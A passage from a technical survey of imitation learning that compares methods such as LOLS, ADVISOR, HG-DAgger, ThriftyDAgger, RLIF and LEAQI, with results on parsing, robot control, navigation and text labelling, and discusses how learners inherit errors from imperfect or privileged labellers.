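Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, measured how much the better labels improve parsing. They trained parsers on newspaper sentences, some with Goldberg and Nivre's 2013 oracle and others with the previous default labeller, which chose a good action where that was obvious and otherwise picked any legal one. They scored each parser by the percentage of words it gave the right parent. In the runs compared here, the labeller also chose the actions that completed the parse of each training sentence.

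When the older labeller also chose the states to train on, the parser scored 83.3%. Training on the states that the learner reached raised this to 87.1%, and replacing the labeller instead raised it to 87.2%. With both changes, the score was 90.7%. In this task, better labels helped about as much as better states, and using both helped more than either alone.

### When the reference policy is bad

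Chang and colleagues considered cases where nobody has a good labeller to switch to, such as a busy website that lays out its pages with hand-written rules. The owners can observe how users respond, but they already have the rules, so a learner that ends up almost as good is useless to them.

Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), learns from costs, as AggreVaTe does. It treats the imperfect labeller as a "reference" that can finish a task from any point. For each training sentence, it runs as follows.

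1. The learner parses the sentence up to some decision, using its own current policy. This is the roll-in.
2. The algorithm tries every legal action at that decision.
3. After each trial action, a random draw decides who completes the sentence. The reference does so with probability β, here 0.5, and the learner does otherwise. This is the roll-out.
4. The algorithm compares each finished tree with the correct one. An action's cost is how much worse its tree is than the best tree found from that decision.
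5. Once steps 1 to 4 have covered every decision in the sentence, the learner updates its policy to favour actions with low costs, and the algorithm moves on to the next sentence.

With β = 1, the reference completes every sentence, and LOLS becomes almost identical to AggreVaTe. This can mislead the learner if the reference is poor. Chang and colleagues construct a small example in which the reference finishes with a loss of 1 after action a and slightly more than 1 after action b. A learner trained on those losses picks a. But b would be far better if the learner, which would not repeat the reference's mistakes, made the later decisions.

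Rolling in with the reference policy has the same problem as behavioural cloning, because the learner never trains on the states its own mistakes lead to.

The guarantee for LOLS combines two comparisons:

β · [J(learner) − J(reference)] + (1 − β) · D ≤ training error term

Here J is the average loss, and D adds up, over all decisions, how much the learner could gain by changing its policy at that decision alone. When the training error term is small, D can be large only if the learner already has a much lower loss than the reference. If the learner is only about as good as the reference, D must therefore be small, so no single change would help much. Chang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that improves one decision at a time needs a number of updates that grows as 2^T, where T is the number of decisions, before no single change helps.

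The parsing experiments used three references: Goldberg and Nivre's oracle, the older default, and a bad reference that took an arbitrary legal action in every state. In every run in this table, the learner did the roll-in.

| Reference | Reference completes | Half and half (LOLS) | Learner completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7% | 90.5% | 86.9% |
| Suboptimal | 87.1% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Bad | 75.8% | 89.4% | 87.5% |

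LOLS lost only about one point when an arbitrary reference replaced the optimal one, while the version that relied on the reference alone lost 15 points. SEARN, which mixes the learned policy with the reference at every decision, fell from 84.0% to 63.4%.

The runs in the last column never used the reference, so their three results should be equal. They differ by 0.7 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures. The 0.2-point gap between 90.7% and 90.5% is therefore probably meaningless. The 1.9-point gap between 89.4% and 87.5% is harder to dismiss. It is also odd, because completing half the sentences with arbitrary actions beat using no reference, and the reference's skill at parsing can't have caused that improvement.

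Mixing can also reduce accuracy when the reference is good. In tagging words by part of speech, accuracy was 95.6% when an optimal reference completed the sentences and 94.1% with LOLS. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models and drops the random draw between the two roll-outs. It trains with a variant of AggreVaTe for a set number of rounds, then switches to PPO++, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and favours those that bring reward.

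LOLS can improve on a bad reference because step 4 compares every finished tree with the correct one. This comparison gives the learner information about the sentence that it could not get by copying the reference's arbitrary actions. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can do without good labels if it has a reliable measure of the outcome.

### Labels that depend on something the learner cannot see

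A learner can also pick up the wrong behaviour from perfect labels. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a row of doors. The first door has a reward of 1 and opens with a code that stays the same in every episode. The other doors open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each episode, has a reward of 2, and the rest have a penalty of 2.

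The labeller knows which door is good and always opens it, but the learner sees identical doors. Over many episodes, the training data contain the labels "open door two", "open door three" and "open door four" equally often, so the learner learns to pick one of them at random. With four doors in total, that earns an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, per episode. Learning the code would have earned 1, but the labeller never chooses the door with the code.

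DAgger does not solve this problem, because the labels for that same view will still be split three ways no matter how many of the learner's states are labelled.

Weihs and colleagues prove a general version. Let o be what the learner observes, and S the full state, which only the labeller observes. If the learner can represent any policy based on o, then training it to match the labeller's action probabilities produces

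π_learner(o) = average of π_labeller(S) over all states S that look like o

This happens because the standard training loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between learner and labeller the imitation gap. Unlike in the parked-van example, where two labellers disagreed about one state, the labels here come from a single consistent labeller and seem contradictory only because the learner cannot tell apart states that the labeller can.

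The average can be poor even without a penalty hidden behind a door. In another example, the learner starts in the middle of a corridor and can see only a short way, and the goal is at the left or right end. The labeller always walks straight to the goal, so half of the labels in the middle are "left" and half are "right". The learner therefore wanders at random until it can see an end.

Suppose the corridor runs 20 squares in each direction and the learner sees one square ahead. A random walk takes 19² = 361 steps on average to get within sight of an end, and the learner then needs another 20 on average to reach the goal. A sensible policy would pick a direction, walk until it saw the end, and turn round if the goal was not there, which would take 39 steps on average. The labeller never demonstrates this search because it never needs to search for the goal.

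In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the learner and its labeller could see. When both had the same range, the learner came close to the best possible policy for that range. Giving the labeller even a slightly longer range made the learner much worse, although it made the labeller better at the task. The largest differences in range did not always produce the worst learners.

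Similar effects appear in more realistic tasks. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) used DAgger to train a robot policy on camera images, with labels from an expert that saw the full state and did the task perfectly. The learner improved quickly, then levelled off. A reinforcement learning method that used the full state only to judge the learner's actions eventually did better. Weihs and colleagues also tested navigation in simulated homes. When the learner had the coordinates of its destination, imitation succeeded 76.7% of the time and reinforcement learning 79.0%. When it had to find an object of a given type, the rates were 13.6% for imitation and 31.6% for reinforcement learning.

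### Deciding when to stop imitating

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, uses imitation where the learner can reproduce the labels and reward where it cannot. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, with the same observations as the learner. In each state, the distance d between the labeller's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's sets the weight on imitation:

w = e^(−αd)

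The learner minimises w times the imitation loss plus (1 − w) times the reinforcement learning loss. In front of the doors, the auxiliary policy cannot predict the labeller's choice, so w is low and the learner relies mostly on reward. ADVISOR reached the full reward of 1 on this task. Imitation alone scored −0.59, reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and the best combination of the two without adaptive weights scored −0.17.

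The same paper tests deliberately bad labels in two grid worlds, one with rivers of lava and one with walls. The labeller gave random actions whenever the learner came close enough to the goal. The maximum reward was 1, and each score is the expected result of the best of ten random training settings.

| Method | Lava, good labels | Lava, corrupted labels | Walls, good labels | Walls, corrupted labels |
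|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Imitation | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Fixed combinations of the two | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| ADVISOR | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The labels were still good everywhere except near the goal, but imitation lost almost all its reward because every successful route passes through that area. The average label error over all states would therefore have been a misleading measure of the damage. Sriraman and colleagues' guarantee for noisy labels does not apply here, because it requires the right action to be more likely than any wrong one, and the labels near the goal were entirely random.

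ADVISOR did well in the lava world because the auxiliary policy could not predict the random labels, so the weight on imitation, w, fell. This weight depends on whether a label can be predicted, regardless of whether it is right, so a labeller that makes the same mistake every time would probably go undetected. For example, the cloned network that always answers "straight ahead" at the edge of the lane is very easy to predict, so w would stay close to 1 and the learner would copy the error.

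### Changing the expert to suit the learner

When the learner cannot follow privileged labels, another option is to change the expert that gives them. Warrington and colleagues did this with A2D (Asymmetric DAgger), which trains the expert and the learner together so that the expert adapts to what the learner can do. In the doors task, the most useful expert would enter the code every time, even though it could see a better door, because the learner could copy that behaviour. This expert would score 1 instead of 2.

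*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that A2D needs an expert that it can modify during training, and that it trains this expert from scratch. This rules out hand-written planners, people, and trained networks that must be used unchanged.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study a milder and more common situation, where the learner's observations reveal most of the state but not all of it. They trained experts on the exact state of simulated walking robots (a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid), then used DAgger to train learners that saw only the last three camera images. They compared this with reinforcement learning from the same images, without an expert.

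The theory starts from the learner's belief, which is the probability of each possible state given the learner's past observations and actions. The decodability error at a given step is 1 minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over episodes. A learner can draw a state from this belief and do what the expert would do there. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, this learner's loss compared with the expert is at most twice the sum of the decodability errors over all steps. With 100 steps and an error of 0.001 at each, the loss is at most 0.2. With an error of 0.01 at each, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

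Randomness in the robot's movements makes the state harder to infer. If a motor command always has the same effect, the learner can combine its past actions with its images to work out where its limbs are. If the effect varies, past actions are less informative, and some of the error may remain however long training lasts. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that DAgger was competitive with reinforcement learning when the movements were predictable, but became less competitive as they added motor noise.

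Song and colleagues also found that the expert trained for the exact conditions of use was not always the best to copy. Experts trained with extra motor noise could produce better learners, and the learners predicted these experts' actions more accurately. Their preferred explanation is that having to cope with noise makes an expert smoother, meaning that it tends to act similarly in similar states, so a learner that slightly misjudges the state still chooses nearly the right action. An expert trained without noise can rely on fine distinctions that the camera does not show.

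None of this helps if the learner has to search for the missing information. The labeller in the corridor would have no reason to search, however smoothly it moved. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) studies this problem, in which learners have to gather information that their teachers already have, and notes that learning to do so from occasional rewards alone often takes an impractical amount of experience.

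### A path planner in a warehouse

*IndustryNav*, a current navigation test, uses a path planner as the labeller. It consists of 24 simulated warehouses with moving forklifts, robots and workers. The A* planner receives an overhead image of the whole warehouse, divides the floor into cells 60 centimetres wide and searches for a route. The learner gets a depth image from its own viewpoint, along with its position, its heading and the goal's position.

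The planner got within two metres of the goal in every run. The learner trained on the planner's actions, which the benchmark lists as DAgger, did so in 52% of runs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, with the same kinds of input as the learner, did so in 74%.

It is tempting to put the whole gap between 100% and 52% down to the planner's overhead view. *IndustryNav* does give some evidence of what that view is worth. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model with no training on the task, succeeded in 59% of runs with a camera and a short memory, and in 81% when it also had the overhead map, although its instructions changed too. But two details of the training complicate the comparison:

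- The planner's perfect score comes from a controller that can steer while moving forward. When it produced training data, it could only go forward, turn left, turn right or stop.
- The paper describes the standard DAgger procedure, but then says that its learner predicts the planner's actions in "the collected trajectories". If those were the planner's own trajectories, the learner never got labels for its own mistakes, and the method was closer to behavioural cloning.

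Training on the planner's labels also carried over poorly to new buildings. On 24 test routes in six of the warehouses, the learner completed 11 when its training had included other routes in those buildings and 6 when it had not. A learner trained by reinforcement learning dropped from 16 routes to 10 in the same comparison. *IndustryNav* treats these results as descriptive because there were so few routes. Since both methods got worse, the drop is not specific to learning from a planner. The planner needs no training and can plan in any building for which it has an overhead image, but the learner cannot acquire that ability from the planner's choice of actions.

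### A score in place of a person

The planner in *IndustryNav* reached every goal, whether or not anything else in the warehouse was moving, but obstacles blocked 5.5% of its forward moves when other things were moving and 3.0% when they were not. Its labels have no room for improvement if they are judged only by whether the planner arrives, but a warehouse manager who cared about damaged pallets would want a labeller that kept further away from the forklifts.

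The same difficulty affects most experiments with programmed experts. Researchers can vary the labeller's quality with a precision impossible with people, for instance by making its labels random only within a certain distance of the goal. But they judge the learner by a score built into the simulator, such as distance travelled or goals reached. A Mario policy that travels 3,000 units gets the same score whether it plays like a person or in a way no person would. These scores measure how much bad labels reduce performance, but not how far the labeller's behaviour is from that of a human target expert.

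Parsing comes closer to human labelling, because annotators judged the correct tree for each sentence. But they judged only the finished tree, and none of them said what the parser should do with "She reads old" on the stack. The dynamic oracle can compute the answer only because the parser's rules are exact and the final score is known.

LOLS and ADVISOR also depend on a score to correct their labellers' mistakes. For a car that is supposed to drive like a particular person, the equivalent score would be its agreement with that person in the states it reaches, and measuring this requires asking the person about those states.

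## Studies of people labelling a robot's mistakes

People who name an action without carrying it out may not name the one they would have taken, so their answers about the states a learner reaches may not be a reliable standard for judging a programmed labeller.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested how well people could reproduce their own control of a robot arm when labelling. Five people each used a game controller five times to make the arm push one object at least 10 centimetres clear of a cluster. They then tried to enter the same movements with a mouse in the study's labelling program. The correlation between the controller and mouse inputs was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. Squaring these correlations shows that one input can predict 36% of the variation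 in the other for rotation and about 5% for extension.

The states came from the people's own runs, so unfamiliarity cannot explain this mismatch. Using a mouse may have caused some of it, since people had to translate their feel for the controller into a distance on a screen.

This makes label error, δ, harder to measure. Engineers who check a program against such labels count the person's inconsistency as the program's error. Even a program that reproduced the person's driving exactly would often seem to disagree with them.

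### Why it is hard to name an action without taking it

Drivers adjust their steering by watching how the car responds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this feedback disappears when the learner has full control, because the car never carries out the person's action. The person might turn the wheel a little, see the car keep drifting and turn it further, so the recorded label is larger than the correction the car needed.

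In DAgger's shared control, which switches at random between the driver and the learner, the car obeys the driver only some of the time. To the driver this can feel like a delay between the wheel and the car, which Kelly and colleagues call perceived actuator lag. They compare it to a problem in aviation, where a pilot trying to steady an aircraft overcorrects and makes it oscillate. People also adapt to controls that respond oddly, so their labels may drift from their normal driving as training goes on.

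In the bachelor's thesis *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2021), Liu argues that people act on what they remember as well as what they see, so they may act differently when they meet the same state twice. For example, a driver halfway between two lanes will continue left if they have just started to overtake, and right if they are finishing. If the learner brought the car there, the person has no earlier plan to continue and must make one up. Liu adds that people think more readily about where an object should go than about the joint movements that would take it there. Liu gives no measurements to support these claims.

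### Demonstrating compared with labelling

In their main experiment, Laskey and colleagues had ten Berkeley students, all familiar with robotics, train the arm in two ways. Each student gave 20 demonstrations, then 40 more for one policy. For the other policy, the robot attempted the task 40 times, in two rounds of 20, and the student watched each attempt at half speed and marked how the arm should have moved. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%.

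The result is usually reversed when the labeller is a program. Laskey and colleagues suggest two causes, poor labels and harder states. The half-trained robot reached positions where the arm had to back up or change direction sharply, so the network had more to learn from the same number of runs. On examples held back from its own training data, the network's error in extending the arm averaged 3.4 millimetres per movement, compared with 2.1 with demonstrations alone. Both causes would raise this error, so the experiment cannot separate them. The experiment also used only two rounds of DAgger, which is very few. In the kart game, the DAgger learner needed 15 rounds before it stopped falling off the track.

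The same paper's simulations suggest that the type of learner also matters. In 100 random grid worlds with a perfect programmed labeller, DAgger clearly outperformed behavioural cloning when the learner was a linear classifier, but the two performed about equally when it was a deep decision tree that could represent the labeller's policy. This fits the later proof by Foster and colleagues that cloning loses little when the learner can represent the expert's policy.

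Laskey and colleagues then replaced 30% of the labels with random actions. Both methods needed more data but still reached the labeller's performance. This is evidence that they can tolerate random errors, but not that they can tolerate a labeller who always underestimates how far the arm must move.

### Letting the person take over

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) gives the person real control. The learner drives until the person decides the car is in danger. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control when ready. HG-DAgger adds only the person's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

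Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car in a random lane roughly every 30 metres. Every learner started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human labels and gained about 2,000 labels in each of five further rounds. In the DAgger runs, the human made 85% of the decisions in the first round and 44% in the last, but those decisions were scattered at random.

In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds as the human controlled fewer decisions. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag the human perceived made the labels worse, but they did not measure the labels' quality.

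They also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles that the person labelling could see. A safety driver sat in the car, and the labeller used a second steering wheel and pedals. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times in about a kilometre of test driving. DAgger collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. HG-DAgger's steering was about 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's, on a measure that compares how often each steering angle occurs.

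Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little driving for firm conclusions. A policy that collides once per kilometre on average still has about a 37% chance of covering a kilometre without a collision, so a difference between zero collisions and one is very weak evidence that the policies differ. The six departures from the road are stronger evidence against cloning than any result here is against DAgger.

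### Who decides when to take over

Human gating requires someone to watch the robot all the time. In robot gating, the learner asks for help, and the person can do something else until it does. One such method is ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, designed to use as little human attention as possible. It asks for help in two kinds of state:

- A novel state is one where several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the human data, choose very different actions.
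- A risky state is one where a second network estimates that the robot will probably fail, even if the state is familiar. A ring jammed against the side of a peg is an example.

The engineers choose how often the robot may ask for help. If they set the rate at 1%, the robot asks when its novelty or risk score is in the top 1% of the values seen so far. It takes back control when its own action would be similar to the person's and its estimated risk is low.

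On a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger's finished policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. But ThriftyDAgger gave the human control for longer and collected about 44 human actions per successful training episode, against 20 for HG-DAgger, so some of its lead may come from having more labels. More labels cannot explain all of it, because a version without the novelty test collected 35 actions per episode and succeeded only 49 times. When a surgical robot had to thread a cable around four pegs, the two methods collected similar numbers of human actions and had similar results, with ThriftyDAgger succeeding in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10.

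A study with ten people gives a clearer reason to let the robot ask for help. Each person supervised three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, they also played a card-matching game between requests, while with HG-DAgger they only watched the robots. The robots still completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger, an average of 9.2 compared with 5.1. Hoque and colleagues think people found it hard to watch three robots. The study measured how well people and partly trained robots worked together, not how much the robots learned from the corrections.

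### Which states go unlabelled

Under either kind of gating, unlike in ordinary DAgger, the states where the robot keeps control get no action label.

With human gating, the unlabelled states are those where the person saw nothing wrong, including any where they were looking elsewhere, and those just before a takeover, when the learner made the mistake. HG-DAgger therefore collects examples of getting back from the edge of the road, but few of the small steering corrections that would have kept the car away from it.

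With robot gating, the unlabelled states are those that the robot rates as familiar and within its ability. If its copies all make the same mistake and the robot still reaches its goal, it never requests a label. For example, a robot that always passes too close to people on its way to the goal could go uncorrected.

The limits on total cost require disagreement rates averaged over all the states the learner visits, which engineers cannot calculate from gated labels alone. They would also need a random sample of the states in which nobody intervened. The gaps also allow a program to label most states and a person to label the rest.

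### How good the corrections are

HG-DAgger assumes that people act well once they have uninterrupted control. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to operate robots by remote control supervised simulated robots during training on three tasks, producing about 2,000 runs. The study scored each action by the best result still possible after it. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

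These percentages do not measure how much each correction mattered. Most of the worse corrections may have done almost no harm, for instance if the person chose a slightly longer route to the same place, and a few of the better ones may have prevented a failure. The percentages also depend on a reference that the researchers built for each task to judge single actions, so any error in the reference affects the result. But relative to the length of an optimal run, interventions were less efficient than full demonstrations for every participant, which suggests that taking over midway is harder than doing the whole task.

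*ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment when a person takes over can make the robot jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. It treats human corrections as a mixture of good and bad. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) observes that an operator's skill and confidence vary from state to state, so it adjusts how closely the learner must follow the human in each state. *Q-OIL* likewise recommends treating corrections as soft guidance. Unlike DAgger, none of these methods assumes that the person's action is correct.

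### Learning from the interruption

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats a person's intervention as a sign that something has gone wrong, without assuming that it shows the learner what to do. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision, for example, is right that something has gone wrong but gives a poor lesson in driving, because the car should never have got so close. The learner gets a reward of −1 for the action just before each intervention and 0 for every other action. Reinforcement learning then trains the learner to behave in ways that lead to as few interventions as possible. Because this training also counts future rewards, the learner can learn to brake gently several seconds earlier, even if nobody has demonstrated that.

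Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of varying skill. A separate value function, which estimates how well things will go after each action, determined when the expert intervened. The expert usually intervened if its action scored higher than the learner's by some margin. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, timed by value function | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
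|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With good timing, the learner far outperformed its weak experts. But the value function that set the timing could be much better than the expert that supplied the actions, and the learner did worse when Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate. As with LOLS, a reliable judgement of what went wrong compensated for poor actions. The HG-DAgger runs lacked this help because their interventions depended on how far the learner's action was from the expert's. The comparison therefore changes both the training method and the quality of the timing.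 In one case, walking with the best expert, a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions scored 113 and beat RLIF.

The hopping results also show that the improvement did not come only from the timing of interruptions. With the weakest expert, the learner still scored 75 when interruptions were random and so carried no information about its mistakes. RLIF starts with a small set of earlier data, and behavioural cloning scored 65 on this task, so the learner may have learned more from the starting data than from its expert.

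Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learner falls short of the best possible policy. Apart from an error term, RLIF's limit depends on the better of two policies, the one the expert follows when acting and the one it uses to judge the learner. DAgger's limit depends only on the policy the expert follows when acting. The proof assumes that the expert would not interrupt a learner that behaved just like the expert. A person might well interrupt such a learner, since people often notice mistakes in others that they make themselves.

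With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, succeeding every time after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. These results show that a person's timing can be good enough, at least where failure is easy to see. Kelly and colleagues had also found some evidence of this. They recorded how much an ensemble of learners disagreed when the person took over, and used the average from the later takeovers as a danger threshold. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from states above the threshold as from states below it.

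### When the expert changes

All these methods treat the person as a fixed source of labels, although people change their minds, get better at a task or grow tired. An ensemble of learners can miss such a change because its members trained on the same old data and can still agree on what the person used to do.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, propose ConformalDAgger, which checks the learner's predictions against the person's latest actions. It puts an interval around each predicted action and adjusts the width q whenever the person supplies the real one:

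q_new = q + (γ/p)(miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the person's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable miss rate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of getting a label at that moment. With α = 0.1, one miss widens the interval nine times as much as one hit narrows it, so the width settles where about one action in ten falls outside. Dividing by p gives more weight to labels that are rarely available. The robot asks for help when the interval gets too wide.

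In simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and the programmed expert switched to a new goal partway through training. With ConformalDAgger, the expert's share of the actions rose from about 20% to 60% in the episode with the switch. With EnsembleDAgger, which relies partly on disagreement within an ensemble, it stayed at about 30%. The methods did not clearly differ when the expert kept the same goal. In a test on a real robot, a person demonstrated wiping a whiteboard in straight lines and then switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot requested more help and learned a clearer zigzag. The researchers scripted that switch, so the test does not measure how often or how fast people change on their own.

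Zhao and colleagues also limited the training data to the most recent examples. DAgger normally keeps all its data, which would have mixed labels for the old goal with labels for the new one, and a policy trained on squared error might then aim between the two goals. But discarding old labels assumes that the person's latest behaviour is what they want. If an operator grew tired and careless, their actions would also fall outside the predicted intervals. The robot would then ask that operator for more labels and gradually discard the better, earlier ones.

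### From robot arms to text and code

None of these experiments had people label text or code, so any conclusion about those tasks is an inference from small samples. Laskey and colleagues studied ten people and checked the consistency of five, *Q-OIL* had eight participants, and the fleet study had ten. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) has a much larger sample, with 3,585 corrections from 120 people. But its robot followed movements planned in advance while participants believed it was learning, so the data cannot show what a learner gains from corrections.

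The figures themselves should not carry over to reviewing a half-written program. A correlation of 0.22 for extending an arm reflects the difficulty of judging millimetres with a mouse, and perceived lag matters only if the system keeps moving. The program stays the same however long the reviewer takes. The reviewer can run it, try a change and undo it, and write the correction in the same form as their own work.

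Other difficulties probably do carry over. A programmer who takes over someone else's half-finished code has no memory of the decisions behind it, and may have no good next line for a design they would never have started. They might rewrite the whole function, which is a useful correction but a poor guide to what should come next. If reviewers mark only the passages that bother them, the rest goes unlabelled, as in HG-DAgger. Someone who reviews several systems at once will probably miss more mistakes.

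RLIF assumes that noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it. This assumption could be weaker for code, because a subtle security flaw may look like good code to everyone who reads it, while a robot dropping a peg is obvious. If no one intervenes, a learner rewarded for avoiding interventions would not be penalized for the flaw.

Researchers could repeat the consistency check on text with little effort. Programmers would finish some partly written programs and, weeks later, look at various points in the same work and say what edit they would make next. The rate at which these answers differed from their original edits would show how much disagreement to expect even from a perfect copy of the programmer. Only disagreement above that rate could be blamed on a programmed labeller.

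## Experiments that pair a cheap labeller with a trusted expert

A person who has time to label only some of the learner's states could leave the rest to a program, but someone or something must then predict which states the program will get wrong. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) adds a second classifier to DAgger to make this prediction. The cheap labellers in its experiments were far worse than the expert, so the results directly test how much a learner inherits from a labeller that often disagrees with the expert.

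### How LEAQI chooses a labeller

Their algorithm, LEAQI (Learning to Query for Imitation), trains a learner that labels text one word at a time. In one task, the learner marks the names of people, places and organisations. A state is the sentence plus the labels the learner has given so far, and an action is the label for the next word. The expert knows the right label for every word. The cheap labeller, which Brantley and colleagues call the heuristic, looks words up in a list of known names. In a sentence about a man called Ellis who worked at Bell Labs, it labels Bell Labs but misses Ellis.

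LEAQI handles each sentence as follows.

1. The learner labels the whole sentence itself. The expert makes none of the decisions, since each one would cost a query.
2. At each word, the algorithm computes the margin z, which is the gap between the scores of the learner's best and second-best labels. It collects a training label with probability b/(b + z). With b = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, a word with a margin of 0 always gets a label, and a word with a margin of 4.5 gets one 10% of the time.
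3. If the word is to get a label, the difference classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic.
4. If it predicts agreement, the heuristic's answer normally goes into the dataset as if the expert had given it. If it predicts a difference, the expert labels the word.
5. Whenever the expert answers, the algorithm records whether the heuristic was right, and this becomes a training example for the difference classifier.
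6. The learner and the difference classifier both retrain on all their data so far.

The difference classifier starts out predicting a difference everywhere, so at first every query goes to the expert.

A false alarm from this classifier wastes the expert's time, but the expert still provides a correct label. Only missed differences add to the label error, δ, because they put wrong labels into the dataset. If the heuristic supplies 60% of the labels and 5% of those are wrong, δ is 3% over the labelled states.

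### Mistakes that produce no feedback

When LEAQI accepts the heuristic's answer, the expert doesn't label the word, so the difference classifier gets no example that could correct a wrong prediction of agreement. Suppose the classifier has been trained on many ordinary words that the heuristic correctly labelled "not a name", and now predicts agreement whenever the heuristic gives that answer. LEAQI will then accept "not a name" for Ellis and every other name missing from the list, and the classifier's later training data will not correct the error.

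The remedy comes from work on "apple tasting" by Helmbold and others in 2000. Someone sorting apples finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it, and so must sometimes taste apples that look bad. LEAQI likewise sends some words to the expert even though the classifier predicts agreement. The basic probability of such a check is

√((m + 1)/t)

where t is the number of expert answers so far for this answer from the heuristic, and m is how often the classifier's prediction turned out wrong. With 3 mistakes in 100, the probability is 20%. With 24 mistakes in 100 it is 50%, and with none in 400 it is 5%. LEAQI also makes checks more likely for answers that the heuristic gives very often. "Not a name" is nearly always right, but the few times it is wrong are the missed names that the learner most needs to see.

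### What the learners inherited

Brantley and colleagues tested LEAQI on three tasks. They simulated the expert with the correct labels from each dataset, and the learner was a single trainable layer on top of BERT, an early language model.

| Task | Heuristic | Quality of the heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Names in English text | List of names taken from Wikipedia | 88% of the names it marks are right, but it finds only 27% of them |
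| Key phrases in scientific text | Program that ranks phrases without training labels | 20% of the phrases it marks are right, and it finds 44% of them |
| Parts of speech in modern Greek | Small dictionary | Covers 10% of words and gets 67% of those right |

In all three tasks, LEAQI used fewer expert labels than ordinary DAgger, where the expert labels every word, and ActiveDAgger, where the expert labels every word the learner is unsure about. For key phrases and Greek, LEAQI also worked better than giving the learner the heuristic's answer as an extra input.

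For names, the methods performed about equally well. LEAQI learned quickly but never quite reached ActiveDAgger's score. Brantley and colleagues suspect that the difference classifier became overconfident too soon, especially about the label "not a name". That would fit the heuristic's main weakness, which is that it misses names. A learner trained on names labelled "not a name" will miss names too.

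Removing the random checks made this much worse. Without them, the learner improved faster at first on names and key phrases but levelled off at a much lower score. Even if many of the heuristic's labels are wrong, they can help a learner that knows almost nothing, but the same errors hold it back later. In Greek the checks made no difference, perhaps because the dictionary gave a placeholder for 90% of words and its failures were easy to predict. When Brantley and colleagues replaced the heuristic with random labels, LEAQI did no worse than ActiveDAgger on any task, because the difference classifier soon learned to send nearly everything to the expert.

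The method might save less effort with a real expert. Brantley and colleagues measured effort by the number of words labelled, but a person has to read the sentence before labelling any word in it. They also point out that when there are only two possible labels, the difference classifier may be as hard to train as the learner, because knowing that the heuristic is wrong is then the same as knowing the right answer.

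The more serious limitation for the lane-keeping car is that the heuristics ignore the learner's earlier choices. The list of names gives "Labs" the same label whatever label the learner gave "Bell". The experiments therefore test a labeller that is weak everywhere, but not one that is good until the learner reaches unfamiliar states. When the learner first reached such a state, the difference classifier would have no examples from there either.

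### When a weak labeller saves expert labels

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) introduced the difference classifier in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* and worked out when it reduces the number of expert labels. In their example, a program learns to classify medical images. A physician gives reliable but expensive labels, and a medical resident gives cheap ones that are sometimes wrong. The images come from a fixed source, so the program's mistakes do not change which images it receives next.

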